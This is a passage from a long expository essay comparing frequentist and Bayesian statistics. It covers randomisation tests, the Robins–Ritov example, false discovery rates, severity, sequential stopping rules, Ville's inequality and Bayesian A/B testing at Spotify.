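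Drawing lots does not guarantee power either. To calculate how often the eight-patient test would detect a five-point improvement, the investigators need to know how much patients vary, which they didn't need to know for α. They also have to keep to their plan, including when to stop. The smallest possible p-value in this trial is 1/70, so a regulator who insists on an α of 0.01 could never accept the trial as evidence, however well the drug worked.

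Bayesians can use random assignment too, although some statisticians have doubted it. *Progress! (on the understanding of the role of randomization in Bayesian inference)* (2013), a post on Gelman's blog, quotes Larry Wasserman as writing in 2008 that ideas such as randomised experiments "don't really have a place in Bayesian inference", a claim to which Gelman had published a reply. Leavitt (2023), in *Randomization-based, Bayesian inference of causal effects*, agrees that experiments are especially credible because investigators know how they assigned the treatments, and derives a Bayesian method from that knowledge instead of from a model of the outcomes.

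### When a Bayesian ignores the known chances

A more conventional Bayesian analysis can lose this information. In 1997 James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov constructed a problem in which the loss is serious.

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its patients respond to a drug, but the test for a response is expensive. It therefore tests only some patients, chosen at random, with known chances that it set using their medical records. These records are extremely detailed. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) suggests imagining 1,000 people with 100,000 recorded characteristics each, so that no two are much alike.

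*The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2012) gives a simple case, shown here for 1,600 patients. Half the patients have a 3/4 chance of being measured, and the other half have a 1/4 chance. Either every patient has a 5/8 probability of responding, or each patient's probability happens to equal their chance of being measured. The table gives the expected numbers.

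| Patients | Measured | Responders if every rate is 5/8 | Responders if rates equal the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with a 3/4 chance | 600 | 375 | 450 |
| 800 with a 1/4 chance | 200 | 125 | 50 |
| All 1,600 | 800 | 500 | 500 |

In both cases, 500 of the 800 measured patients respond, or 5/8. The true share among all 1,600 patients is also 5/8 in the first case, but it is 1/2 in the second, where the hospital measured too many of the patients who respond.

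The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool of survey sampling, corrects for this by counting each responder as 1 divided by their chance of being measured. A responder with a 1/4 chance counts as four people, because about three similar patients went unmeasured for each one measured. The estimator gives (450 ÷ 3/4) + (50 ÷ 1/4) = 800 responders out of 1,600 in the second case and 1,000 responders in the first, both correct. Robins and Wasserman give a margin of error that holds for any pattern of responses. With 10,000 patients and no chance below 1/4, the estimate will be within 5.4 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time.

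A Bayesian starts with a prior for the response rates. The known chances multiply the likelihood by the same amount whatever those rates are, so they cancel out of the posterior. Unless the prior links response rates to the chances, the Bayesian gets the same answer as someone who doesn't know the chances and can't tell the two cases apart. Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator that ignores the chances can be reliable for every possible pattern of response rates, however large the sample.

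Ritov and colleagues argue that a Bayesian who takes beliefs seriously has no reason to link a person's chance of selection to the trait being studied. In their example, a university uses everything it knows about its students to decide whom to survey, and a statistician wants to know only how many are firstborn. Learning each student's chance of selection would hardly change the statistician's beliefs about who is firstborn.

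The economist Christopher Sims replied that a Bayesian can divide each response by its known chance and then model the results. Robins and Wasserman agree that this works, as does a suitably chosen prior that depends on the chances. They call it "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone would bother, since the frequentist estimator already exists. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, adds that such priors can't represent beliefs, because a statistician would need different priors to estimate different quantities from the same data.

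*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) offers a better reply because it gives Bayesians a reason to change the prior other than copying frequentists. A prior that treats response rates and chances of being measured as unrelated makes a strong assumption, even though it looks like an admission of ignorance. Across thousands of independent characteristics, any accidental links between the two nearly cancel, so the prior puts almost all its probability on the measured patients being typical. Linero calls such a prior "dogmatic". In one of his models, recording more characteristics concentrates the prior further on this conclusion, although it is no reason to worry less about selection. Someone who thinks the second case in the table is possible should therefore reject this prior and include the chances of being measured in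 the model.

The blog post *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) keeps the same prior but changes how the Bayesian uses the posterior. The Bayesian combines the posterior with the known rule for choosing patients to predict what other samples would have looked like. The result is roughly the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

That estimator also has problems. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) retells a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu about a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing only one. A statistician arranges to pick Sambo, an average elephant, with probability 99/100, and each of the others with probability 1/4,900. If Sambo is weighed, the estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of his weight. If Jumbo, the biggest, is weighed, the estimate is 4,900 times his weight. Every possible estimate is absurd, even though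 the estimates average out to the correct total over many draws.

Datta and Polson also simulate cases where response rates are unrelated to the chances. In these cases, a simple Bayesian estimator that ignores the chances has a much smaller average squared error than Horvitz–Thompson, about a fifth as large in one setting. When response rates and the chances are related, the Bayesian estimator is biased, as it would be in the second case in the table.

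The example is a good argument for using known chances when they vary from patient to patient. It applies less to an ordinary drug trial, where everyone usually has the same chance of getting the drug. Robins and Wasserman note that if every patient has a 1/2 chance of being measured, a suitable Bayesian posterior approaches the truth as fast as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does.

### Disagreement over priors

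The company that makes a drug may be optimistic about it, while the regulator has seen most such drugs fail. In the ten-patient example, the two priors gave probabilities of 0.87 and 0.43 that the drug works, so if approval requires more than one half, the decision depends on which prior is used. But both sides can agree that the "eight or more" rule approves a useless drug at most 5.5% of the time.

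The company and the regulator still have to agree on the rule. Any cutoff corresponds to some combination of prior odds and judgments about how serious each kind of error is, so the same disagreement arises again when they choose α. But they can settle it for many drugs at once, before anyone has seen the data, when it is harder to tell which choice will favour whom. A Bayesian regulator could get some of the same benefit by publishing its prior in advance, although the company might never accept that prior as its own.

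The statistician Norman Matloff debated priors with the biostatistician Frank Harrell on X in March 2025 and later compiled the thread as *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis* (Matloff, 2025). Matloff accepts priors based on earlier data, which he considers frequentist. He objects to priors based on what he calls feelings, because nobody can check them against the data and one doctor's will differ from another's. He says people may use such priors to invest their own money, but not in medical research, which is a public good.

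Another participant suggested trying several priors to see whether the answer changes. Matloff replied that if it doesn't, one is basically back to frequentist statistics, and if it does, there is no way to know which answer is correct.

Harrell called the objectivity of frequentist methods an "old illusion". Matloff had cited the bell curve as an example of an assumption that people can check. Harrell replied that checking it takes a surprisingly large sample, and that accepting or rejecting it distorts the error rates of the analysis that follows.

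Harrell has a good objection to tests that assume a normal distribution, but a randomisation test controls α without that assumption. Investigators must still choose the outcome, the test statistic and α. Those choices are subjective too, but the public can see them and the investigators can commit to them before the trial.

Matloff also gives weak support to Neyman–Pearson tests in particular. He opposes significance testing, and he complained that about 90% of Harrell's case against frequentism was directed at tests. His argument about priors supports confidence intervals as much as it supports tests.

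### Who needs the long run

Harrell had also written that he no longer believed in infinitely many repetitions of identical experiments. Matloff gave much the same answer as Neyman and James, using the example of a gambler who, over a lifetime, meets many different situations in which the chance of winning is about 0.22. Harrell was unconvinced, since in his view a good poker player judges the chance of winning this hand against these opponents, and that situation occurs only once.

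The statistician Arman Oganisian then asked what to tell a doctor who wants the probability that the patient now in the clinic will relapse within a year. Matloff would say that a certain percentage of people like this patient relapse, and would warn that unknown factors could make this patient's case very different. Oganisian called that a valid frequentist answer to a different question.

Both sides have a point, because they have different people in mind. A regulator rules on hundreds of drugs, so a procedure's error rates describe what will happen over its long run of decisions. A patient deciding whether to take one of those drugs has no such long run, and neither does a small company with a single product, although the company may have to accept the regulator's procedure anyway.

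Even for the regulator, α may be the wrong long-run figure, because it limits the share of useless drugs that get approved, while patients would probably rather know what share of approved drugs are useless.

### How many rejections are wrong

The false discovery rate is the expected share of statistically significant results that are false positives. Suppose investigators test 1,000 possible effects, of which 300 are real, with an α of 0.05 and a power of 0.85. On average, they would get 255 true positives and 35 false positives, so about 12% of their significant results would be false.

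- Of the 300 real effects, they detect 0.85 × 300 = 255.
- Of the 700 that are not real, they wrongly reject the null hypothesis for 0.05 × 700 = 35.

They reject 290 null hypotheses altogether, and 35 of those rejections are wrong, which is 12%. If only 100 of the 1,000 effects are real, there are 85 correct rejections and 45 wrong ones, so the false discovery rate is 35%. Writing π for the share of tested effects that are real, the general formula is

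false discovery rate = α(1 − π) ÷ (α(1 − π) + power × π)

| Share of tested effects that are real | Correct rejections per 1,000 tests | Wrong rejections | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 425 | 25 | 6% |
| 30% | 255 | 35 | 12% |
| 10% | 85 | 45 | 35% |
| 5% | 42.5 | 47.5 | 53% |

The test is the same in every row, so α and power alone don't determine the false discovery rate. The missing number, π, is a prior probability, although an investigator with a long enough track record could estimate it as a frequency.

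In *Neyman-Pearson Hypothesis Testing, Epistemic Reliability and Pragmatic Value-Laden Asymmetric Error Risks*, Kubiak, Kawalec and Kiersztyn (2021) conclude that Neyman–Pearson tests don't guarantee even the minimal reliability of leading to true conclusions more often than false ones. With the α and power used here, their formulas imply that most rejections are wrong if fewer than about one in 18 tested effects are real, and that most failures to reject are wrong if more than about 86% are real. Neither result depends on fraud, bad measurements or journals that publish only positive findings, which Kubiak and colleagues deliberately leave out.

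This is a strong objection to reading α as the chance that a positive result is mistaken, but a weaker one to controlling α, because a regulator can use error rates to lower the false discovery rate. If the regulator also requires a second, independent trial to reject the null hypothesis, the combined α is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the combined power is 0.85², or about 0.72. With 10% of effects real, the false discovery rate falls from 35% to 3%, but the regulator misses 28% of real effects instead of 15%.

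The false discovery rate is an average over strong and weak results, so it understates the chance that a borderline rejection is false. Suppose the test is one-sided and its statistic is normally distributed. A result that only just reaches the cutoff is about 2.3 times as probable under the alternative as under the null. If 30% of tested effects are real, the null hypothesis still has a 51% chance of being true after such a result, compared with 12% for rejections in general. If 10% are real, the chance is 80%.

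### Cox's two instruments

David Cox's example of a laboratory that tosses a coin to choose an instrument shows the same difficulty without prior probabilities. The difficulty is worse when the instruments differ more. Suppose one has a standard error of 1 unit and the other 10 units, and the laboratory is testing whether a quantity is 0 or 10.

For an overall α of 5%, the most powerful test rejects the null value of 0 when the reading is above about 5.1 with the good instrument or about 12.8 with the poor one, because those two readings have the same likelihood ratio. The Type I error rate is then almost zero with the good instrument and 10% with the poor one. If the laboratory used the poor one, reporting the 5% average would be misleading.

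Frequentists can answer as Fisher did, by setting α at 5% for the instrument actually used, which statisticians call conditioning. The overall α is still 5%, but average power falls from 69% to 63%. Many scientists would gladly accept that loss to get an error rate that describes the measurement the laboratory made.

The same approach works for randomised trials. Zhang and Zhao consider a trial in which a coin toss decides whether each of ten women and ten men gets a drug. By chance, only two of the women get it. A test that considers every possible assignment would include many with a better balance of the sexes. They suggest comparing the result only with other assignments in which exactly two women are treated, and they prove that the Type I error rate among those assignments is still at most α.

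Deciding where conditioning should stop is harder. Suppose four of the eight blood-pressure patients are women, and three of them were among the four who got the drug. Only 16 of the 70 choices have that pattern, so if the test conditions on it, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, and no result can be significant at the 5% level. Conditioning on exactly who got the drug would leave only one choice, making a test impossible. A Bayesian can condition on all the data without this problem, but needs a prior.

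### Severe testing

Cox considered error rates relevant to single results. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, give two justifications for treating a low p-value as evidence against the null hypothesis. The first is that people who do so will seldom reject true hypotheses. The second is that the data at hand are strong evidence against the null only if a true null would very probably have produced a less discordant result.

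Mayo and Spanos develop the second justification in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (2006). They say that a claim has passed a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well if the claim were false. Mayo compares such a test to an exam in which a high score is evidence about the particular student. Inductive behaviour, by contrast, justifies passing high-scoring students only because doing so is rarely a mistake.

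We calculate severity after the trial, for a particular claim and result. The blood-pressure trial has 85 patients in each arm, which gives a standard error of 0.153. If the drug group does better by 0.35 standard deviations, the result is 2.28 standard errors above zero and the test rejects "no difference". The severity of the claim that the true improvement is more than 0.2 is how often the trial would show less than 0.35 if the improvement were exactly 0.2.

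| Claim about the true improvement, in standard deviations | Severity |
|---|---|
| More than 0 | 0.99 |
| More than 0.2 | 0.84 |
| More than 0.35 | 0.50 |
| More than 0.5 | 0.16 |

The trial is therefore good evidence that the drug has some effect, but poor evidence that it produces the improvement of half a standard deviation that the investigators hoped for. Reporting only that the test rejected the null hypothesis would not distinguish these two claims. Severity is also useful when a test fails to reject. If the observed difference had been only 0.1, the investigators could have ruled out a benefit as large as 0.5, because the claim that the improvement is less than 0.5 would have a severity above 0.99. They could not have ruled out a benefit as small as 0.2, because the claim that the improvement is less than 0.2 would have a severity of only 0.74.

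Kubiak and colleagues think this answers a different question from theirs. Following the philosopher Guillaume Rochefort-Maranda, they separate how strongly one result supports a hypothesis from how credible the procedure is in general, which doesn't depend on the result. A high severity for one claim therefore doesn't lower the procedure's false discovery rate.

A Bayesian critic can object that severity leaves out the prior. Suppose one in ten such drugs improves blood pressure by half a standard deviation and the rest do nothing. An observed difference of 0.35 standard deviations is about 8.4 times as probable if the drug works, so the probability that it works is 0.48. The claim that the drug has an effect has passed with a severity of 0.99 but is still slightly more likely to be false than true. Mayo and Spanos would not regard this as a contradiction, because severity measures "how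 well probed" a claim is, not how probable. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the drug must also consider the probability that it works.

In this trial, the severities equal the posterior probabilities that a Bayesian with a uniform prior for the improvement would calculate. Severity is still a different quantity from the posterior, because the two would differ if the investigators had measured twenty unrelated outcomes and reported only the best. Even if the drug did nothing, at least one of the twenty would look this good about 20% of the time, so the severity of "more than 0" would drop from 0.99 to 0.80. The posterior calculated from the reported outcome alone would stay at 0.99. To be equally cautious, the Bayesian would have to use a different prior or model all twenty outcomes.

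## What happens when results are watched as they arrive

Testing one outcome repeatedly as the data arrive gives a useless drug extra chances to look effective, much as measuring twenty outcomes gives it twenty chances. The effect is weaker with repeated testing because each test reuses the data from earlier tests.

Suppose investigators test for a difference at the 5% level after each batch of patients and stop at the first significant result. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the probability that they will get a significant result when the two treatments are equally good. It also gives the stricter level each test needs to keep the overall Type I error rate at 5%.

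| Number of equally spaced looks | Type I error rate with every test at 5% | Level for each test that keeps the overall rate at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | |
| 1,000 | 53% | |
| No limit | 100% | |

Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give a false positive rate of 40%, but ten looks at accumulating results give 19% because their data overlap. If the looks continue indefinitely, the rate still approaches 100%, because the test statistic keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

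The frequentist remedy is to decide in advance how many times to look at the results and to use the stricter significance level. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with the first table of such levels simple enough for most doctors. According to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 90% power, investigators need 168 patients if they look once, but must be ready to recruit up to 200 if they look five times and 220 if they look ten times. The repeated looks give them a good chance of stopping early.

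Pocock applies the remedy to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last analysis, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. Investigators who had planned a single analysis could reject "no difference" at the 5% level, but those who had planned five could not, because they would need a p-value below 0.0158. The two cases have the same data and differ only in what the investigators would have done if an earlier result had been more striking.

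### The likelihood principle

Many Bayesians think this difference should not affect the conclusion. Under the likelihood principle, two results provide the same evidence about a parameter if the likelihood of one is a fixed multiple of the likelihood of the other at every value of the parameter.

Suppose the hospital in the ten-patient trial had instead planned to enroll patients until two had failed to respond, and the second failure happened to be the tenth patient. The data are still eight responders and two failures, but their probability is now 9θ⁸(1 − θ)² instead of 45θ⁸(1 − θ)², because the last patient must be a failure and the other failure can fall in any of nine places. The 9 and the 45 cancel in both the likelihood ratio and Bayes' theorem, so the likelihood ratio is still 6.9 and the posterior probabilities for the two priors are still 0.87 and 0.43.

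The p-value does change. Under the new plan, a result at least as extreme as this one requires at most one failure among the first nine patients. At a response rate of 0.5, this has probability 10/512, or 0.020, compared with 0.055 under the original plan. A test at the 5% level would reject the null hypothesis under the new plan but not under the original.

Leonard Savage learned of the idea that conclusions should not depend on the stopping rule from the statistician George Barnard in 1952. Error Statistics' *George Barnard's birthday* (2017) quotes Savage's later recollection that he had thought it a scandal for anyone in the profession to advance "an idea so patently wrong", and could now scarcely believe that some people resisted "an idea so patently right". *The next steps* (Etz, 2016) recounts that the biostatistician Jerome Cornfield, who in the mid-1960s gave up frequentist methods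 for monitoring trials, opened a 1966 paper by asking whether conclusions depend only on the data or also on the stopping rule.

In a 1959 discussion recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, Peter Armitage, who developed sequential methods for medical trials, agreed that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but he counted this against Bayesian methods. He was thinking of someone who deliberately stops an investigation once the results have moved far enough from the hypothesis.

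Error Statistics' *U-Phil Blogging the Likelihood Principle New Summary* (2012) describes an experimenter who keeps sampling until the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens at the 169th observation. The likelihood is proportional to the one from an experiment planned in advance to have 169 observations. But going by Pocock's figures, someone who checks the result after every observation has roughly a 40% chance of reaching 1.96 standard errors by the 169th even if the true average is zero. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would report a 97.5% probability that the true average lies on the observed side of zero, and a patient enough experimenter could always obtain such a report.

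Armitage's objection is therefore sound against a Bayesian who uses a uniform prior and treats a posterior probability of 97.5% as grounds for rejection. Whether it is sound against other Bayesians depends on a theorem about Bayes factors.

### The captain and the sequential test

During the Second World War, the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs and recording which did better. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes the economist's memoir on the standard statistical advice, which was to fire, say, 1,000 pairs. The Navy would then call design A superior if it won more than 53% of them and design B superior if A won fewer than 47%. If the designs were equally good, this rule would wrongly name a winner about 5% of the time.

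Captain Garret Schuyler thought it wasteful to fire every round planned for a test. He told W. Allen Wallis that a wise, experienced ordnance officer would often see within a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that one design was obviously better and the rest of the firing was unnecessary.

Wallis directed the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, where Friedman also worked. In his account, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), he and Friedman suspected that a test designed to stop early could outperform the fixed-sample test. Friedman thought the idea might be bigger than any they would have again, but Wallis doubted that they knew enough mathematics, so they took it to Abraham Wald. Wald was unenthusiastic. The next day he phoned to say that such tests might exist but would probably be less powerful than the existing ones.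 A day later he phoned again to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to make them.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses the likelihood ratio of the alternative to the null, recalculated after every observation. The investigator rejects the null hypothesis if the ratio rises to an upper boundary A, accepts it if the ratio falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise takes another observation. Wald set the boundaries at

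A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

Every sequence of data that ends at the upper boundary is at least A times as probable under the alternative as under the null. Together, these sequences have probability 1 − β under the alternative and α under the null. So 1 − β is at least A × α, and A can be at most (1 − β)/α. The same argument at the lower boundary shows that B must be at least β/(1 − α).

Wald's formulas treat these limits as equalities, although the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. This makes the test somewhat stricter than intended. In a simulation by QuantEcon with targets of 0.05 for α and 0.10 for β, the actual error rates were 0.012 and 0.022.

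With an α of 0.05 and a β of 0.20, the boundaries for the hospital's drug are 16 and 0.21. Each response multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the first six patients all respond, the ratio reaches 16.8 and the hospital adopts the drug. If the first two patients both fail to respond, the ratio falls to 0.16 and the hospital declines it. If eight of the first ten patients respond and the ratio has not yet crossed a boundary, it is 6.9 and the hospital enrolls an eleventh patient.

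The saving is larger in the blood-pressure trial, which needed 85 patients per arm for an α of 0.025 and a power of 90%. If investigators enroll patients in pairs, one in each arm, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 48 pairs when the drug works as hoped and 34 when it does nothing. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis. But the theorem concerns two exact hypotheses, and an unlucky trial can run well beyond 85 pairs.

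QuantEcon's *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules* measures the benefit of the captain's hunch in a simulated problem where each observation adds 1.25 to the loss and each wrong decision adds 100. The best fixed-sample rule takes 8 observations and has an expected loss of 18.33. The best sequential rule takes an average of 7.5 observations and has an expected loss of about 12.3. Nearly all the improvement comes from wrong decisions, which fall from about 8% to under 3% because the sequential rule takes fewer observations in easy cases and more in hard ones.

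QuantEcon calls the fixed-sample rule frequentist and the sequential rule Bayesian, but it also notes that both are Bayes rules, since they use the same prior and losses. Wald's own test uses neither a prior nor losses. The captain was right that a fixed sample is wasteful, but that doesn't favor the frequentist or the Bayesian approach.

### Ville's inequality

Suppose an investigator uses only the upper boundary and never has to stop. By a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that a Bayes factor against it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the investigator looks. A useless drug therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever producing a Bayes factor of 20.

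The proof has three steps.

1. The Bayes factor starts at 1. Each new observation multiplies it by that observation's probability under the alternative, averaged over what is currently believed about the effect, divided by its probability under the null. If the null is true, the expected multiplier is the sum of p₀(x) × p₁(x)/p₀(x) over all possible observations x. The p₀(x) terms cancel and leave the sum of p₁(x), which is 1. In the hospital's trial, for example, ½ × 1.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 1. However the data have gone so far, then, the expected value of the next Bayes factor equals the present one.
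2. Suppose the investigator stops when the Bayes factor reaches 1/α, or else at some final look. No step changes the expected value, so the expected Bayes factor at the time of stopping is still 1.
3. Let q be the probability of reaching 1/α by the final look. Those cases alone contribute at least q × 1/α to the expected value, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So q/α is at most 1, and q is at most α. This holds however distant the final look is, so it also holds with no final look at all.

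A gambler playing fair games is in the same position. Someone who starts with one dollar and can't borrow has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching twenty dollars, no matter how they decide when to stop playing.

The prior for the effect doesn't have to be accurate, but it must be proper, because otherwise the probabilities in the first step don't add up to 1. The guarantee requires stronger evidence than a single two-sided test at 5%, which needs a result 1.96 standard errors from zero. With a bell-curve prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 (in units of the variation between individuals), a Bayes factor of 20 needs a result 3.0 to 3.3 standard errors from zero for groups of 100 to 5,000 people.

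This answers Armitage's objection for Bayes factors, but not for posterior probabilities, which also depend on the prior odds. Someone who starts out 90% sure that a drug works needs a Bayes factor of only 2.1 to become 95% sure. Ville's inequality then allows a Type I error rate as high as 47%, so nearly half of the useless drugs might reach the 95% mark. If nine in ten such drugs work, though, at least 95% of those that reach the mark will work, whatever the stopping rule.

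A Bayesian will cite the 95% and a frequentist the 47%. *Evidence in Sequential Trials* describes the debate as deadlocked because each side presupposes its own framework and judges by its own standards. It also limits the Bayesian claim to stopping rules that depend only on the data. If investigators stop because a colleague told them the drug failed elsewhere, the decision to stop is itself evidence, and a Bayesian has to take it into account.

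### Three tiers of guarantee

Companies that run experiments online face this problem every day, because the results appear on a screen as they arrive. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a new one, compares a measure such as the share who sign up, and then decides whether to release the new version to everyone.

Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, argue that people discuss Bayesian testing as one method when it is a family of methods with very different properties. Both work on Spotify's experimentation platform. They sort the common combinations of prior and stopping rule into three tiers by how well each controls errors:

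- **Tier 1** includes any method that stops according to the posterior. The posterior is a valid statement of belief whenever the company stops, but nothing limits the error rates.
- **Tier 2** requires a proper prior and a company that ships only when the Bayes factor passes 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the Type I error rate is then at most α.
- **Tier 3** adds an empirical Bayes prior, which the company fits to the results of its own past experiments. If the fit is good, this also controls the false discovery rate and improves the estimates of how large the effects are.

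Schultzberg and Frånberg's first simulation tests the boundary between the lowest two tiers. Individual results have a standard deviation of 1, and the new version either has no effect or improves the average by 0.2. The simulated company checks the results after every 50 users per group, up to 5,000. They repeat this 10,000 times.

| The company stops when | Type I error rate | Average users per group at stopping, if the effect is real |
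|---|---|---|
| The p-value is below 0.05 | 0.303 | 185 |
| The new version is 95% likely to be better (uniform prior) | 0.303 | 185 |
| The expected loss is below 0.02 (uniform prior) | 0.499 | 85 |
| The Bayes factor passes 20 (prior standard deviation 0.2) | 0.019 | 502 |
| The Bayes factor passes 20 (prior standard deviation 0.4) | 0.016 | 525 |

The first two rows are identical because, with a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the new version is better equals one minus the one-sided p-value, so the two rules are the same. A company that switches to this kind of Bayesian testing so that it can check results at any time will still ship 30% of its useless changes.

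The Bayes factor rules keep the error rate well below 5%, partly because the table counts only errors in favour of the new version. Doubling the prior's standard deviation hardly affects the error rate and increases the average sample size by about 5%. Frequentists use the same statistic in the "mixture sequential probability ratio test", where they call the prior a "mixing distribution". The second tier is therefore as much a frequentist method as a Bayesian one.

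### Stopping when the expected loss is small

The third row of the table is a rule that Chris Stucchio proposed in 2015 for VWO, a commercial testing platform. A company using the rule stops the test when it expects to lose very little by choosing the version that looks better, allowing for the chance that the other is really better, and then ships the version that is ahead. With a uniform prior, the test stops by about 800 users per group even if the two versions are tied, because by then any difference is probably small. If the change does nothing, the new version is ahead half the time, so the Type I error rate is about 50%.

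Stucchio never meant the rule to limit that rate. Shipping a useless change doesn't reduce sign-ups, so a company that cares only about sign-ups loses nothing by it. Schultzberg and Frånberg test this defence in a simulation where 70% of changes have no effect. They measure regret, which here is the size of the effect whenever the company decides wrongly, plus a fixed cost for each change it ships, such as maintaining extra code.

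When shipping costs nothing, Stucchio's rule has the lowest regret of the four methods compared, but a company using it ships about half of all changes. Once the cost reaches about 2% of the average size of a real effect, the company does better by waiting for a Bayes factor of 2, and then it ships only 18% of changes. At higher costs, stricter rules do better still. The defence therefore works for rewording a button, but probably not for a new feature that engineers must maintain for years.

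Schultzberg and Frånberg also argue that choosing costs and choosing error rates are usually equivalent. If a company is testing two exact hypotheses and pays a fixed amount for each observation, each false positive and each missed improvement, its cheapest policy is to stop when the Bayes factor crosses an upper or a lower threshold. By Ville's inequality, the upper threshold also limits the Type I error rate. This extends the link between costs and cutoffs in the ten-patient trial to sequential testing.

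However, the limit may be uninformative. In one of their examples, with a more detailed model of a company's costs, the best policy is to launch at a Bayes factor of about 0.42, even though the data then favour "no effect" by more than two to one. Ville's inequality limits the Type I error rate to 1/0.42, or about 240%, which rules nothing out because no error rate can exceed 100%. Costs and error rates lead to similar rules only when mistakes are expensive enough to justify waiting for strong evidence.

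### Learning the prior from past experiments

Stopping early also distorts estimates, because experiments tend to stop when luck has exaggerated the effect. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulates trials with ten looks and a true effect of 0.35. In those that reached significance, the average estimate was 0.53. A Bayesian can partly correct this by reporting the posterior mean under a prior centred on zero, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

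An empirical Bayes prior uses the company's past experiments to set the strength of this pull. Schultzberg and Frånberg describe a prior that combines the share of past changes that had no effect with a bell curve for the effects of the rest. Their second simulation compares such priors with the frequentist methods that companies with mature testing programmes use. The true effect is again 0.2, the maximum is 1,000 users per group, and there are 5,000 repetitions. The last column is the square root of the average squared error among experiments that had a real effect and stopped before the maximum.

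| Method | Type I error rate | Power | Average users per group | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential test, 14 planned looks | 0.051 | 0.996 | 430 | 0.077 |
| Frequentist intervals valid at every look | 0.013 | 0.955 | 392 | 0.132 |
| Bayes factor, simple bell-curve prior | 0.011 | 0.941 | 405 | 0.055 |
| Bayes factor, empirical prior with the true values | 0.003 | 0.899 | 478 | 0.052 |
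| Bayes factor, prior fitted only to past successes | 0.013 | 0.953 | 388 | 0.067 |
| Bayes factor, prior fitted to two mixed programmes | 0.007 | 0.910 | 432 | 0.102 |

The empirical prior with the true values gives the most accurate estimates, but a simple bell curve does nearly as well without any record of past experiments. The comparison favours the bell curve, because its standard deviation of 0.2 matches the true effect. Using a bad record can be worse than using none. When the company fits its prior to a mixture of two programmes, one of which has larger effects, the prior pulls estimates towards zero too weakly, and they are less accurate than those from the group sequential test. Schultzberg and Frånberg add that a frequentist could also pull estimates towards zero after stopping, although few do.

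An empirical prior has a clearer advantage when a company watches many measures at once. In the third simulation, each experiment has ten measures, and the company ships if any of them passes. All ten have real effects in 30% of experiments, and none do in the rest. For each measure, the company adds 0.7, the weight for no effect, to 0.3 times the Bayes factor, and requires the total to pass 20. The Bayes factor must then reach about 64, so the prior makes the test stricter without a separate correction for the number of measures.

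With the true prior, the company ships 6.8% of useless changes, and about 13% of what it ships is useless. A prior fitted to 30 to 50 representative past experiments does about as well, although its estimates take about 200 experiments to stabilise. If the company keeps records only of its successes, the fitted prior implies that nearly every change works, so the required Bayes factor falls back to 20 and the company ships about 20% of useless changes. If its records mix two programmes, it ships about 10% of useless changes. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help in either case.

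### Why Spotify kept its frequentist tests

Spotify analyses all its production experiments with frequentist methods. It says it wants evidence that people trust, results that are hard to misread and experiments that are hard to set up wrongly. Its teams constantly read one another's results, so a second framework would mean two ways to plan, monitor and interpret an experiment. The company has not found a benefit large enough to justify that.

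It acknowledges that a well-fitted empirical prior would be a real advantage, but warns that it may be hard to maintain. Sign-up rates barely move in most experiments while click-through rates move easily, so a prior fitted to both doesn't suit either one. Fitting a separate prior for each measure would mean going back through many old experiments whenever someone invents a new measure. Effects also tend to shrink as a programme runs out of easy improvements, so even an accurate record of past effects goes out of date.

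Spotify agrees that Bayesian results are easier to interpret but finds this a less convincing argument for Bayesian methods. It says it has never seen product decisions get worse because someone read a confidence interval as a statement of probability.

A defender of Bayesian testing can reply that much of this criticism concerns default settings. Few people who have watched hundreds of product changes fail would hold a uniform prior, so a Bayesian can call the test with the 30% error rate a misuse of the method, just as a frequentist can with repeated testing at 5%. Spotify says it knows of no commercial platform that offers stopping by Bayes factor, which is a fair criticism of the platforms rather than the method.

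The argument about two frameworks supports having only one, but it doesn't determine which. A company that had started with Bayes factors could use it to refuse to add frequentist tests. Firms that run long series of experiments benefit most from controlling their long-run error rates, but they are also the most likely to have the records that an empirical prior needs. Spotify itself says that organisations with one mature programme, consistent measures and statisticians to maintain the prior can get real value from it.

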